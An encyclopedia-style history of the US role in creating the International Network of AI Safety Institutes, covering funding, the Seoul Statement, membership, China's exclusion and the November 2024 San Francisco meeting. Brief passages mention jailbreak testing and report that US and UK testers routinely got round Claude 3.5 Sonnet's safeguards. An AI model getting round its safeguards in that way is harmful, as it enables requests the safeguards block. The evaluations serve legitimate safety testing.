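# The United States and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 to 2026

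## AI safety institutes and the US institute before the Network, 2023 to spring 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that study and test advanced AI systems and compare their methods. The U.S. Department of Commerce launched it in May 2024, and the United States was its first chair. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US role is worth following because American companies build most of the leading models, and because the US government gave its own institute a new name and mandate in June 2025, about a year after it started the group.

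### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023, when the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a single type of institution, a technical body inside government with a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. "Safety" here concerns only the most capable general-purpose models and the serious harm they might do or help someone do, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. Other agencies mostly handle questions such as whether a bank's lending software treats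 applicants fairly.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, divided its work into research, testing and guidance in a 2024 public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*). Researchers study why models produce the outputs they do and which safeguards work. Testers examine particular models, before release if possible. The institute then publishes guidance for developers on good practice. Kelly conceded that it is unusual for one government body to do all three. She said the people who write the guidance need to work closely with the people who run the tests, because much in the field is still unsettled and advice that is sound today may be wrong in six months.

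Unlike a regulator, an institute of this kind cannot order a company to act or punish it for refusing. It can only persuade, though that may have some effect. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, gave the example of a bank's technology chief who reads the institute's guidance on preventing misuse and then asks an AI supplier to show that it complies. In CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Allen and Georgia Adamson compared the institutes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency whose crash tests and star ratings car makers quote in their advertising. The comparison is a little generous, since that agency can also set binding standards and order recalls.

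One future member of the Network, the EU AI Office, does enforce law. The Office is part of the European Commission and applies the EU's AI Act, under which it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, denied that the Office is a safety institute. The Commission had designed the Office's job around the AI Act and added the duties of a safety institute late, and companies may be less open with a tester that can also penalise them.

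### Evaluations and benchmarks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers use to compare models.

A government may want to know whether a model could help an amateur with dangerous chemistry. Its testers might write 200 multiple-choice questions that trained chemists can answer and most other people cannot, then count how many each model answers correctly. If last year's model got 90 right and this year's gets 150, the score has risen from 45 to 75 per cent. The questions and the counting rule together make up a benchmark. The score alone doesn't show whether the model would help an amateur, because the developer may have trained it to refuse such questions from the public, and a model that answers textbook questions correctly may still be useless to someone working in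 a laboratory. A fuller evaluation would therefore include attempts to get round the refusals ("jailbreaks") and longer practical tasks that experts mark. Scores also depend on test conditions. A team that lets the model use a search tool will probably get a higher score on the same 200 questions than a team that does not.

The British institute was the first to publish much about its evaluations. According to Araujo and colleagues, these tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, could carry out chains of actions without supervision, and could resist jailbreaks. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues still found no comparable account from the US institute, although its plans were more detailed than the British institute's.

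AI companies were already testing their own models, so governments had to explain why they should test them too. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that the firms could not "mark their own homework". Kelly told CSIS that companies have a commercial interest in safe products, but that the government has knowledge they lack. She cited the expertise of the defence and intelligence agencies in cyber operations, and of the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security in biological risks. She also pointed out that different laboratories and non-profit groups were each producing their own version of good practice, and nobody was in a position to say which was best. The same argument applies between countries, and it became part of the case for the Network.

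### The US AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were in Britain for the Bletchley summit, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to carry out the department's share of the order. The announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), tasked the institute with helping to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and with providing places where researchers could test for new risks. It also committed the institute, which did not yet have a director, to aligning its work with that of similar bodies in allied countries, and named the British one.

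The department placed US AISI in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST already had experience with voluntary testing. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) reports that since 2017 the agency has tested and ranked facial recognition programs that developers choose to submit. Early in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Raimondo appointed Kelly, who had worked on the executive order at the White House, as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training language models on human feedback, became head of AI safety that April. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups, formed in February, supplied outside expertise.

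The executive order placed one binding requirement on AI developers but did not make US AISI responsible for enforcing it. Companies that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, roughly ten times what the largest models of the day had needed, had to report the model and the results of their safety tests to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department, held the legal authority for this requirement under the Defense Production Act. Kelly told CSIS in July 2024 that the bureau had not yet finished the detailed rules.

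US AISI depended on the companies' goodwill. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would accept outside testing, and a year later Kelly said that all of them had committed to work with her institute. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Anthropic reached formal agreements with the institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. When Raimondo launched the Network in May 2024, the institute therefore had promises of early access but no such agreement with either company.

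US AISI also had no statute defining its tasks. Congress has passed no act giving an agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that because a department had created the institute by administrative decision, a department could also alter or abolish it. A Senate bill of 18 April 2024, summarised in the AGORA database's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have established the institute by statute and required an international coalition on AI standards. The bill is now defunct. Industry resistance was hardly the obstacle, since Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter that October asking Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year.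 President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the institute its first $10 million in the budget for fiscal year 2024. The money was for specialists in finding dangerous capabilities, a joint research centre, and support for the consortium, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The same budget cut funding for NIST, the institute's parent agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from a group that campaigns for more such spending, puts the cut at over 10 per cent. For the following year, the administration asked for another $47.7 million for both the institute and wider work on AI standards and testing.

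| Body | Money announced by autumn 2024 | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | About £50 million (about $65 million) a year | Yearly level promised until 2030 | CSIS; Centre for Future Generations |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Office of Senator Todd Young |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up of the whole office | Centre for Future Generations |
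| Canada's planned institute | C$50 million (about $36 million) | Five years | CSIS; Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million (about $37 million) | Set-up grant of 2022 | Centre for Future Generations |

These sums cover different periods, but advocates sometimes compared them as if they covered the same one. The Center for AI Policy wrote that the United States had announced the least money among the institutes it looked at, which is true of the totals. But Canada's funding comes to only about $7 million a year, and CSIS found that most annual budgets were close to $10 million, so the American budget was ordinary. Britain's was exceptional, at more than six times the size of the American budget. It was also much more secure than the American one, because Congress decides NIST's funding every year.

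Staff numbers are rougher. Araujo and colleagues put US AISI's staff at around a dozen in the autumn of 2024 and the British institute's at dozens of researchers. CSIS wrote at about the same time that the more established institutes typically had 20 to 30 staff, and it expected the EU AI Office's safety unit to have about 50. On either count, the United States had one of the smaller public teams for testing AI systems, although it had most of the leading AI companies.

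### Agreements between two partners

The institutes first worked together in pairs. At Bletchley, Raimondo had promised a formal partnership with Britain, and on 1 April 2024 she and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that month that many companies were waiting for the two institutes to work out common rules for evaluations.

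The published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the two institutes intend to do. They intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and computing infrastructure, carry out at least one joint test, collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges. The joint test was to be on a publicly accessible model, so neither institute had to disclose its dealings with a company over an unreleased one. The institutes would share information only as far as national law and their contracts allowed, so a developer could give one institute access on terms that excluded the other.

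In practice, Britain had more to share. Kelly said that by July her institute had been able to draw on test suites the British team had built, many of them public through Inspect, the team's free software for running evaluations. The United States could offer proximity to the AI companies and a standards agency with a long-standing reputation.

The second agreement came within the week, at a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for US and EU ministers. US AISI and the EU AI Office undertook to set up a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, told Science|Business that she thought this commitment "broader in scope" than the American deal with Britain. It was also looser,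 with no joint test. The first session did not take place until 11 July. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) reports that officials concentrated on the watermarking of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure and weather modelling. These were reasonable topics for two governments to discuss, but very different from testing whether a model can help to build a weapon. Britain meanwhile made its own arrangements with Canada and France.

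Linking all ten of the Network's eventual members through bilateral agreements would take 45 separate agreements, and nothing would make them consistent. Washington and London might settle on one way of testing a model for cyber risks while Washington and Brussels settled on another. Developers would then face several tests for the same danger, with scores that nobody could compare. CSIS noted that governments did not yet have a common definition even of a "frontier" model or a "secure" system.

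The arrangement also served the newer institutes poorly. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use evaluations from abroad, and Araujo and colleagues thought that Canada and the EU might end up in a similar position. Each would have had to negotiate separately with the UK and the US for methods it had not helped design. A larger group could help with this and with duplicated research, but it could do less about confidentiality, since the same laws and company contracts would still apply.

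In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, the speech she prepared for signing the British agreement, Raimondo predicted that many separate links between government-backed scientific bodies would grow into a "global network of AI safety". Seven weeks later, at the summit in Seoul, she announced a single group for all of these bodies.

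## Why the United States proposed the Network, May to October 2024

On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union opened the AI Seoul Summit with a virtual session. Britain and South Korea hosted the summit as a follow-up to Bletchley. The leaders signed a statement of intent to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. Raimondo announced the same day that the United States would help launch such a network and invite the institutes to meet in California. The signatories had agreed on little beyond the general aim, so the planned meeting gave the United States an early say in what the network would become.

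### Raimondo's announcement and the strategic vision

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes Raimondo's plan in only a few lines. Her department and US AISI would "help launch" a scientific network of AI safety institutes and other government-backed scientific offices working on AI safety. That wording left room for governments without an institute to join. The network would extend US AISI's existing links with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU AI Office. Raimondo did not announce a list of members, a budget or a procedure for making decisions.

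She said the institutes would meet in the San Francisco area. US AISI intended to host them there before the end of the year and had recently opened an office in the area, partly to recruit. In August, Kelly said at an event of the Washington AI Network (2024), a discussion forum unrelated to the institutes' Network, that about half her team worked from that office, close to the AI companies.

The strategic vision that Raimondo released that day set out US AISI's mission and goals. It starts from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute's staff wanted to address the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI, immature testing methods, and weak coordination within and between countries. Their three goals were to advance the science, spread good practice, and support "institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety". International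 work fell mainly under the third goal. In the vision, then, international cooperation was chiefly a way to get better measurements, although Raimondo's own comments that day were more political.

### What the Seoul Statement committed its signatories to

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They expressed a "shared intent" to work towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, and to try to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable. Methods are interoperable when one institute can understand and use another's results without starting again.

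The signatories then said that this work "may include" strengthening each other's capacity for research and testing, sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging evaluations or creating them together, and setting up shared technical resources. It might also include promoting research security, meaning precautions against the theft or misuse of scientific work. Governments would share information about models and build joint evaluations only where appropriate.

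The text is firmer on coordination, stating that the signatories intend to define priorities together, report progress and promote international standards. It mentions the Network in one sentence near the end, as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It does not specify who those partners are, who would lead them, who would pay or when they would meet, and it does not commit signatories to any further action.

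The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* says the work "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring incidents, although the leaders had agreed only that it "may include" these. The Statement is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, a wider text on safety, innovation and inclusivity that the UK government also published. In the Declaration, the leaders promised to encourage cooperation by "nurturing networks" between institutes. The plural "networks" suggests they may not have had one particular organisation in mind.

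### Competing claims to have founded it

Sunak said he was "delighted we have got agreement today for a network" and noted that Britain had launched the first institute six months earlier. Donelan described the institutes in other countries as a response to her "call to arms". The British press release does not mention Raimondo's plan.

Some American accounts, by contrast, emphasized the U.S. role in launching the network. By September, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) referred to Raimondo's "announcement of the launch" and omitted the Seoul Statement. Allen and Adamson, in their CSIS paper, credited Raimondo with the launch and the United States with "spearheading" the initiative, though they called the Seoul Statement its founding document. Courtney Lang, however, writing for the Atlantic Council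 (2024), credited only the Statement, which she wrote "establishes" the network.

Lang's reading goes further than the text, which states only an ambition to develop a network. But Raimondo's department did not claim sole credit in May either, writing that it was building on an understanding "achieved by the Republic of Korea and our other partners". It is probably fairest to say that eleven governments agreed on the project and the United States organised the body. Britain had provided the model for the institutes and started the summits at which leaders could endorse it. The United States set the date and place of the first meeting and, in September, announced the members.

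Their influence on the wording signed in Seoul is harder to establish. In the July interview, Allen told Kelly he was sure the United States had been very influential in the negotiations, and she neither confirmed nor denied it.

### The reasons officials gave

Kelly explained the Network in that interview with CSIS, on 31 July, and again at the Washington AI Network event on 12 August. She first said that the world was spending far less on AI safety than on AI development, so the institutes should not spend their share of the money duplicating each other's work. Canadians were strong on reducing risks, Singaporeans on detecting and authenticating synthetic content (text, images, audio or video made or altered by AI), and the British had built up a stock of evaluations. Ministers had made their commitments at the summits, and the Network was meant to "bring the nerds together" to work out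 the details.

There is little reason to doubt this motive, since an institute with a small budget and staff had much to gain from other countries' test suites. Allen and Adamson made the same argument in terms of economies of scale, but they also warned that collaboration takes staff time and perhaps money. That burden is considerable for a small team, which helps explain why Allen and Adamson urged the Network to pick a few projects and finish them.

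Kelly also wanted governments to agree on methods before they legislated. She expected more countries to set up institutes and pass AI laws, and thought some consensus on testing and reducing risks would be useful by then. She said more closely aligned standards would mean "we're not putting up roadblocks to innovation". She did not specify whose innovation, but Allen said common measurements would be "really helpful to U.S. companies", because those companies led frontier research and would otherwise face differing national requirements.

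He gave the example of a safety score out of ten, where the European Union might insist on a ten and the United States accept a five. A company could manage this if both governments measured the score in the same way, but otherwise it would need separate compliance departments and scientific work for each country. Kelly endorsed this argument about company costs after the analyst raised it, answering that global alignment on what safety should look like was "one of the outcomes that we want to see".

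Even if Allen's argument is right, the benefit is limited. A common scale does not bring the required scores closer together, and the Seoul signatories had specified that they would act in line with their own governance frameworks. In 2024 the EU AI Office was also the only future member with a regulatory role, so for the rest of the group the burden of conflicting rules was still only a prediction.

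Raimondo put more weight on who would write the rules. On 21 May she said that the United States had to work with its partners so that the "rules of the road" for AI would be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". In September she spoke of "our allies and like-minded partners", and Kelly had told CSIS that the Network was for conversations between "trusted allies and partners". In these remarks, neither official named the countries whose rules they wanted to avoid.

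The Network's members were mostly advisory bodies, so its methods could become "rules of the road" only if legislators, regulators or large customers took them up. Kelly's preferred precedent was aircraft safety, where countries across the world had adopted requirements that reflected American expertise. She conceded that those standards were requirements, while her institute issued guidance and best practices.

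Kelly and Raimondo cited trust more often than any other reason. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," Kelly said, and Raimondo put it more briefly: "Safety fosters innovation". On this view, people and businesses buy more AI when they believe that somebody competent has tested it. Allen gave the example of an electric car with a 10 per cent chance of catching fire, which few people would buy. His paper with Adamson compared safety work to brakes, without which nobody would dare to drive fast. These comparisons are plausible, but none of the four gave evidence that a government test makes customers more willing to use a model.

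The argument was also politically convenient because it let an American administration support safety work without appearing to slow its own industry. Allen and Adamson recommended that the institutes use the summits to move the discussion from "doom and gloom" towards trust and adoption, which they thought would appeal more to politicians.

### Influence over rules that bind American companies

The analysts Allen and Adamson gave the most specific account of American self-interest. They argued that the Network would help shape safety practices that would "predominantly affect U.S. companies", and that the United States should therefore want a strong position in it. Their example was the EU's AI Act, which places special duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order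 and close to what the leading models already on sale had used.

Article 56 of the Act left the details of those developers' obligations to codes of practice, which would cover how companies identify, assess, manage and report "systemic" risks. The EU AI Office had to have the codes ready by 2 May 2025. Almost all the developers were American. Allen and Adamson reasoned that the Office had little time and might borrow from the Network's work if it was mature enough. American officials in the Network could then help write safety norms that the EU would later apply to American firms. If the Office chose to work alone, those officials would at least have direct contact with it.

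This prediction was rather hopeful, since the Network would first meet in late November, little more than five months before the deadline, and had no agreed methods at that point. The suggested motive is an inference. In their statements that summer and autumn, Kelly and Raimondo spoke of alignment and leadership, and neither presented the Network as a way to influence the European code. Kelly came closest when she agreed with Allen about the burden on companies.

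The CSIS paper discloses in its closing lines that it received financial support from Microsoft, which develops and sells advanced AI and had an interest in cheaper compliance and a friendlier European code. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and anyone can check its account of Article 56 against the Act. But the funding is a reason for some caution about how readily the paper treats the interests of the United States and those of its AI companies as the same.

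ICFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an analysis from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, attributes the spread of institutes partly to each country's wish to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. Some AI companies told the think tank that they had chosen to work with the British institute more because it did the best work than because it had started early. American officials could not assume that hosting the first meeting would keep the United States in the lead.

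### Leadership and how to earn it

Kelly wanted the United States to lead. "We need to be leading on AI safety as well as AI innovation," she told CSIS, attributing the thought to Raimondo, and she said the choice of San Francisco for the first meeting reflected an American leadership role that she hoped to "maintain and grow". She also wanted the Network to be decentralised and nimble. Decentralisation was one of the main lessons she had taken from talking to people who ran other international organisations. The two aims are compatible if leading means contributing the most and setting the pace, but they would conflict if it meant making the Network's final decisions.

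Allen and Adamson considered what American leadership of the Network should involve. They observed that by default the Network had no leader, and its members would act by consensus or let each government opt in to the projects it liked. Consensus would make it hard to do anything substantial. A rotating chair might be ineffective or favour the country that held it. They proposed that a member's influence should grow with the time, money and expertise it contributed, which in practice would probably favour the American and British institutes. They wrote that the United States should aspire to lead, but that it should "commit the resources and time that positions it to deserve to lead".

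They also suggested that the members agree on a research agenda in San Francisco, meet perhaps every six months, and have something to show at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They said that more mature institutes, such as those of the United States, Britain and Singapore, could do more of the work at first, while Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a similar hierarchy. A small steering group would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and one to three seats that rotated among other core members. This would have protected American influence even in a year of low funding. Under the CSIS proposal, influence depended on continued spending, and Congress had so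 far funded US AISI for a single year.

### The September announcement

Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, announced on 18 September that their departments would host the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Technical experts from each member's institute, or an equivalent government office, would agree on priorities and start working together before the Paris summit. Experts from companies, universities and civil society could attend parts of the event. Blinken called the Network a "cornerstone" of international collaboration on AI safety. His department's involvement gave the scientists' meeting some diplomatic weight. Kelly had already described the State Department as a very close partner that agreed America should lead on safety.

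In an Associated Press interview published by ABC News as *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, Raimondo called the event the "first get-down-to-work meeting". She wanted countries to set standards on the risks of synthetic content and on malicious use. On testing models before release, she said that "right now, it's all voluntary" and that the country probably needed to move beyond that, which would require Congress to act. Her position was stronger than that of Kelly, who regularly stressed that her institute was not a regulator. Raimondo's remarks suggest that she saw shared test methods as a possible basis for US law.

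The United States would host the meeting about two weeks after its presidential election. Donald Trump had promised to undo Biden's signature AI policy, so the members would know by then whether U.S. policy was likely to change.

### Which governments became members

The September announcement was also the first to name the initial members. The table lists the institutes that Allen and Adamson found in their survey that autumn.

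| Government | Signed the Seoul Statement | Initial member | State of its institute, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Announced in November 2023 and at work |
| Japan, Singapore | Yes | Yes | Set up in early 2024, still hiring |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | AI Office with a safety unit, still hiring |
| Canada, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| France | Yes | Yes | Evaluation programme at two research bodies, no official institute |
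| Australia | Yes | Yes | No clear statement of plans |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No clear statement of plans |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | No | None listed |

Germany and Italy were not on the September list, although Araujo and colleagues count both among the countries that committed at Seoul to helping develop the network. Raimondo and Blinken gave no reason. The lack of an institute does not explain their absence, because Australia and Kenya were included without one. Representation by the European Union might explain it, but the EU also represented France, which was on the list. France may have been treated differently because it had an evaluation programme under way and was about to host the next summit. Germany and Italy may also have decided not to join.

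Kenya's inclusion is easier to explain. Kelly said in August that it was "very important" to have voices from developing countries in the Network or at its meeting, and to help such countries build their own capacity. She mentioned exchanges already under way with Kenya. In July she had listed Kenya among the countries where institutes were appearing, which surprised Allen, who had not heard of one there. In a later paper, Allen and Adamson wrote that Kenya had not yet said clearly whether it would create an institute.

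Kenya was the only African member and the only one from outside the Seoul group. Its inclusion fits a wish for broader representation better than one for equally strong technical partners. Allen and Adamson favored a different approach, in which any government that wanted to join could do so if it showed a minimum of expertise. Others could take part through partnerships with bodies such as the G20 or the OECD. A strict expertise requirement might have excluded Kenya.

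### The case for and against leaving China out

China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not on the list of Network members, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) pointed out. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, adds that China was not a party to the Seoul Statement either. China's absence therefore began in May with the choice of signatories, and the Americans carried it over into the Network's membership.

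Asked about China in August, Kelly said the United States was focusing on "countries that have safety institutes that are really trying to advance this work". She added that she and other American officials had held a productive discussion of AI safety with Chinese counterparts in Geneva, and otherwise referred the question to the State Department. In September, Raimondo told the Associated Press that her department was "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", which seemed to leave room for individual Chinese scientists to attend. DigiChina reports that some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting, though China was not a formal member of the Network.

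China did not meet Kelly's criterion in 2024 because it had no official institute. But IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identifies several Chinese institutions with government links that were doing similar work, and Raimondo's May announcement had explicitly allowed for government-backed offices other than institutes. The United States had also applied the criterion generously to Kenya and Australia. The criterion could no longer justify excluding China after February 2025, when, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its self-described counterpart to the institutes abroad. The Network's membership has stayed the same.

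Security is a better argument for exclusion. Members would discuss how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and good tests are also useful to somebody who wants to exploit that ability. In an October 2024 policy memorandum, the White House warned that foreign competitors had used research collaborations, among other techniques, to collect American scientific insights. A small group of governments that already trusted one another would also find it easier to agree and to speak frankly. Allen and Adamson considered that cohesion an asset that any expansion might dilute. The Geneva talks gave the two governments another place to discuss the worst risks.

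But Kelly's own statement that AI development and deployment do not stop at borders was an argument for including China, the largest AI power missing from the list. A benchmark that ten governments agree on does little to reveal what a Chinese developer's next model can do. Raimondo also made part of this case, perhaps unintentionally, when she said that every country ought to agree that using AI for bioterrorism or in nuclear weapons is bad and "ought to be able to work together to prevent them". At the Seoul summit, a Chinese company was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and so agreed to take input from governments and safety institutes on when a risk becomes unmanageable. But the Chinese government had no part in the group of institutes that would work out how to measure such risks.

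The security argument is convincing for unreleased models and tests of dangerous capabilities, but much weaker for work on models that anyone can download, where Kelly thought joint testing might begin. A tiered membership, which IAPS considered, could have reflected this difference by allowing affiliates and observers to contribute without belonging to the core. IAPS also expected that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. The Americans instead occasionally invited Chinese scientists, which required no decision about China's status and gave China no say in the Network's priorities.

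### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October, four weeks before the San Francisco meeting, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gave the security agencies instructions on AI. It made US AISI the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary safety testing before and after a model's release. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), stressed the institute's new arrangements for working with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy.

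The institute had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. The tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave harmfully without human direction, or automate the development of other models with such capabilities. In the same period, the institute had to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as science, mathematics and writing code. It had to report its findings to the president within 270 days and every year after that. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests of what models could do in cyber operations.

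These tasks made US AISI a more valuable partner, but probably also a more guarded one. Other agencies had to send it the results of their AI safety tests within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Its staff would therefore know more about what models could do, but could share less of what they knew with colleagues in Paris or Nairobi.

The memorandum gave the State Department the lead on international work. The department had 120 days to write a strategy for advancing international norms on AI, in coordination with Commerce and several other agencies. The strategy would cover allies and partners, the United Nations, the G7 and technical organisations, and include guidance on engaging with competitors. The passages on the institute and on international policy do not name the Network, although State and Commerce were about to host its first meeting.

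The same passages contain the plainest official statement of what the United States wanted from international work on AI. The norms it promoted were to be "as consistent as possible with United States domestic AI governance", including Biden's executive order, and with international texts that the United States already supported. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the administration wrote that the country had historically led the world in developing "the tests, standards, and norms" for new technologies and should do the same for AI. The analysts' inference about influence was therefore close to written policy by October, although the memorandum does not mention the European code and presents the aim more as a matter of security and democratic values than of costs to companies.

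Little of this would bind the next president, who would take office on 20 January 2025. The State Department's strategy was not due until 21 February, the institute's guidance and first tests until 22 April, and its report to the president until 21 July.

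## The San Francisco meeting and the mission statement, November 2024

The Network first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 at the Golden Gate Club in the Presidio, a former army post in San Francisco. The US Departments of Commerce and State jointly hosted the meeting. Hundreds of people from government, industry and universities attended, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. All ten members sent representatives, including Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU AI Office, and Clara Chappaz, France's first minister for AI. Kenya sent Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, according to *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* by KBC, the country's public broadcaster. Scientists from governments outside the Network also took part.

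The ten members had prepared most of the documents before the meeting opened. According to the US government's fact sheet on the launch, which NIST published on the first day, these included an agreed mission statement, a joint statement on risk assessment, the results of a small pilot test, and a research agenda on synthetic content, for which governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million. The members could therefore use the two days to discuss next steps, above all what they could show at the Paris summit in February. Kelly said at a Reuters conference in December that the meeting had more technical experts in hoodies than a typical diplomatic meeting, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024).

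### The three working topics

The programme had separate tracks for synthetic content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses). The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes the tracks most fully.

In the synthetic content track, participants discussed ways to show where content came from, such as digital watermarks, and safeguards to stop models from producing illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's officials expected that education, regulation and market measures would have to supplement the technical methods, which were still developing. In December, Kelly said that watermarks were still so easy to tamper with that authorities could not yet write guidance for industry.

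The testing track's longer-term goal was what the Commission called "complementary testing". Presumably this meant that members could build on each other's tests instead of repeating them. The pilot test, on one of Meta's models, was the prototype. In the third track, members were to endorse the risk assessment statement and decide how to develop it before Paris.

Synthetic content was a slightly odd first topic for the safety institutes. Governments had set them up to study the most serious harms from the most capable models, and faking a photograph does not require one. But people were already using faked images for fraud and abuse, and officials could discuss watermarks without revealing secrets. That probably made agreement easier than it would have been on tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

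Several members had shared the preparatory work. American experts led the pilot test with British and Singaporean colleagues, and the EU AI Office coordinated the risk assessment statement with Britain.

### What Raimondo, Schumer and Amodei said

In her keynote, published as prepared under the title *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo asked the audience to keep two principles in mind: developers should not release models that will endanger people, and AI should serve people rather than the other way round. She spent much of the speech on employment, which lay outside the Network's remit. She said that American companies had once arranged their supply chains purely for efficiency and profit, that workers had watched their jobs disappear, and that she did not want the same to happen with AI.

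She said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." Her institute, US AISI, had no power to stop a release, and shortly afterwards she described it as "not a regulator". In September she had favoured moving beyond voluntary testing, but in San Francisco she argued that the institute's work would help industry avoid "overly burdensome regulation".

Certifying a model would also have been difficult in practice. That week US AISI and its British counterpart published their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raimondo praised the test as the first of its kind by two governments. TIME reported that both teams could routinely get round the safeguards meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. The teams said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. If certification had required safeguards that hold, probably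 no leading model would have passed.

In a recorded message, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, said that the United States and its allies must make sure that the Chinese Communist Party "does not write the rules of the road". Raimondo had used the same phrase in May without naming a country. TIME called China's absence from the Network notable, and reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a new "reasoning" model the same day, thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1. The day before, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task, in contrast to Raimondo's warning against developing AI as fast as possible.

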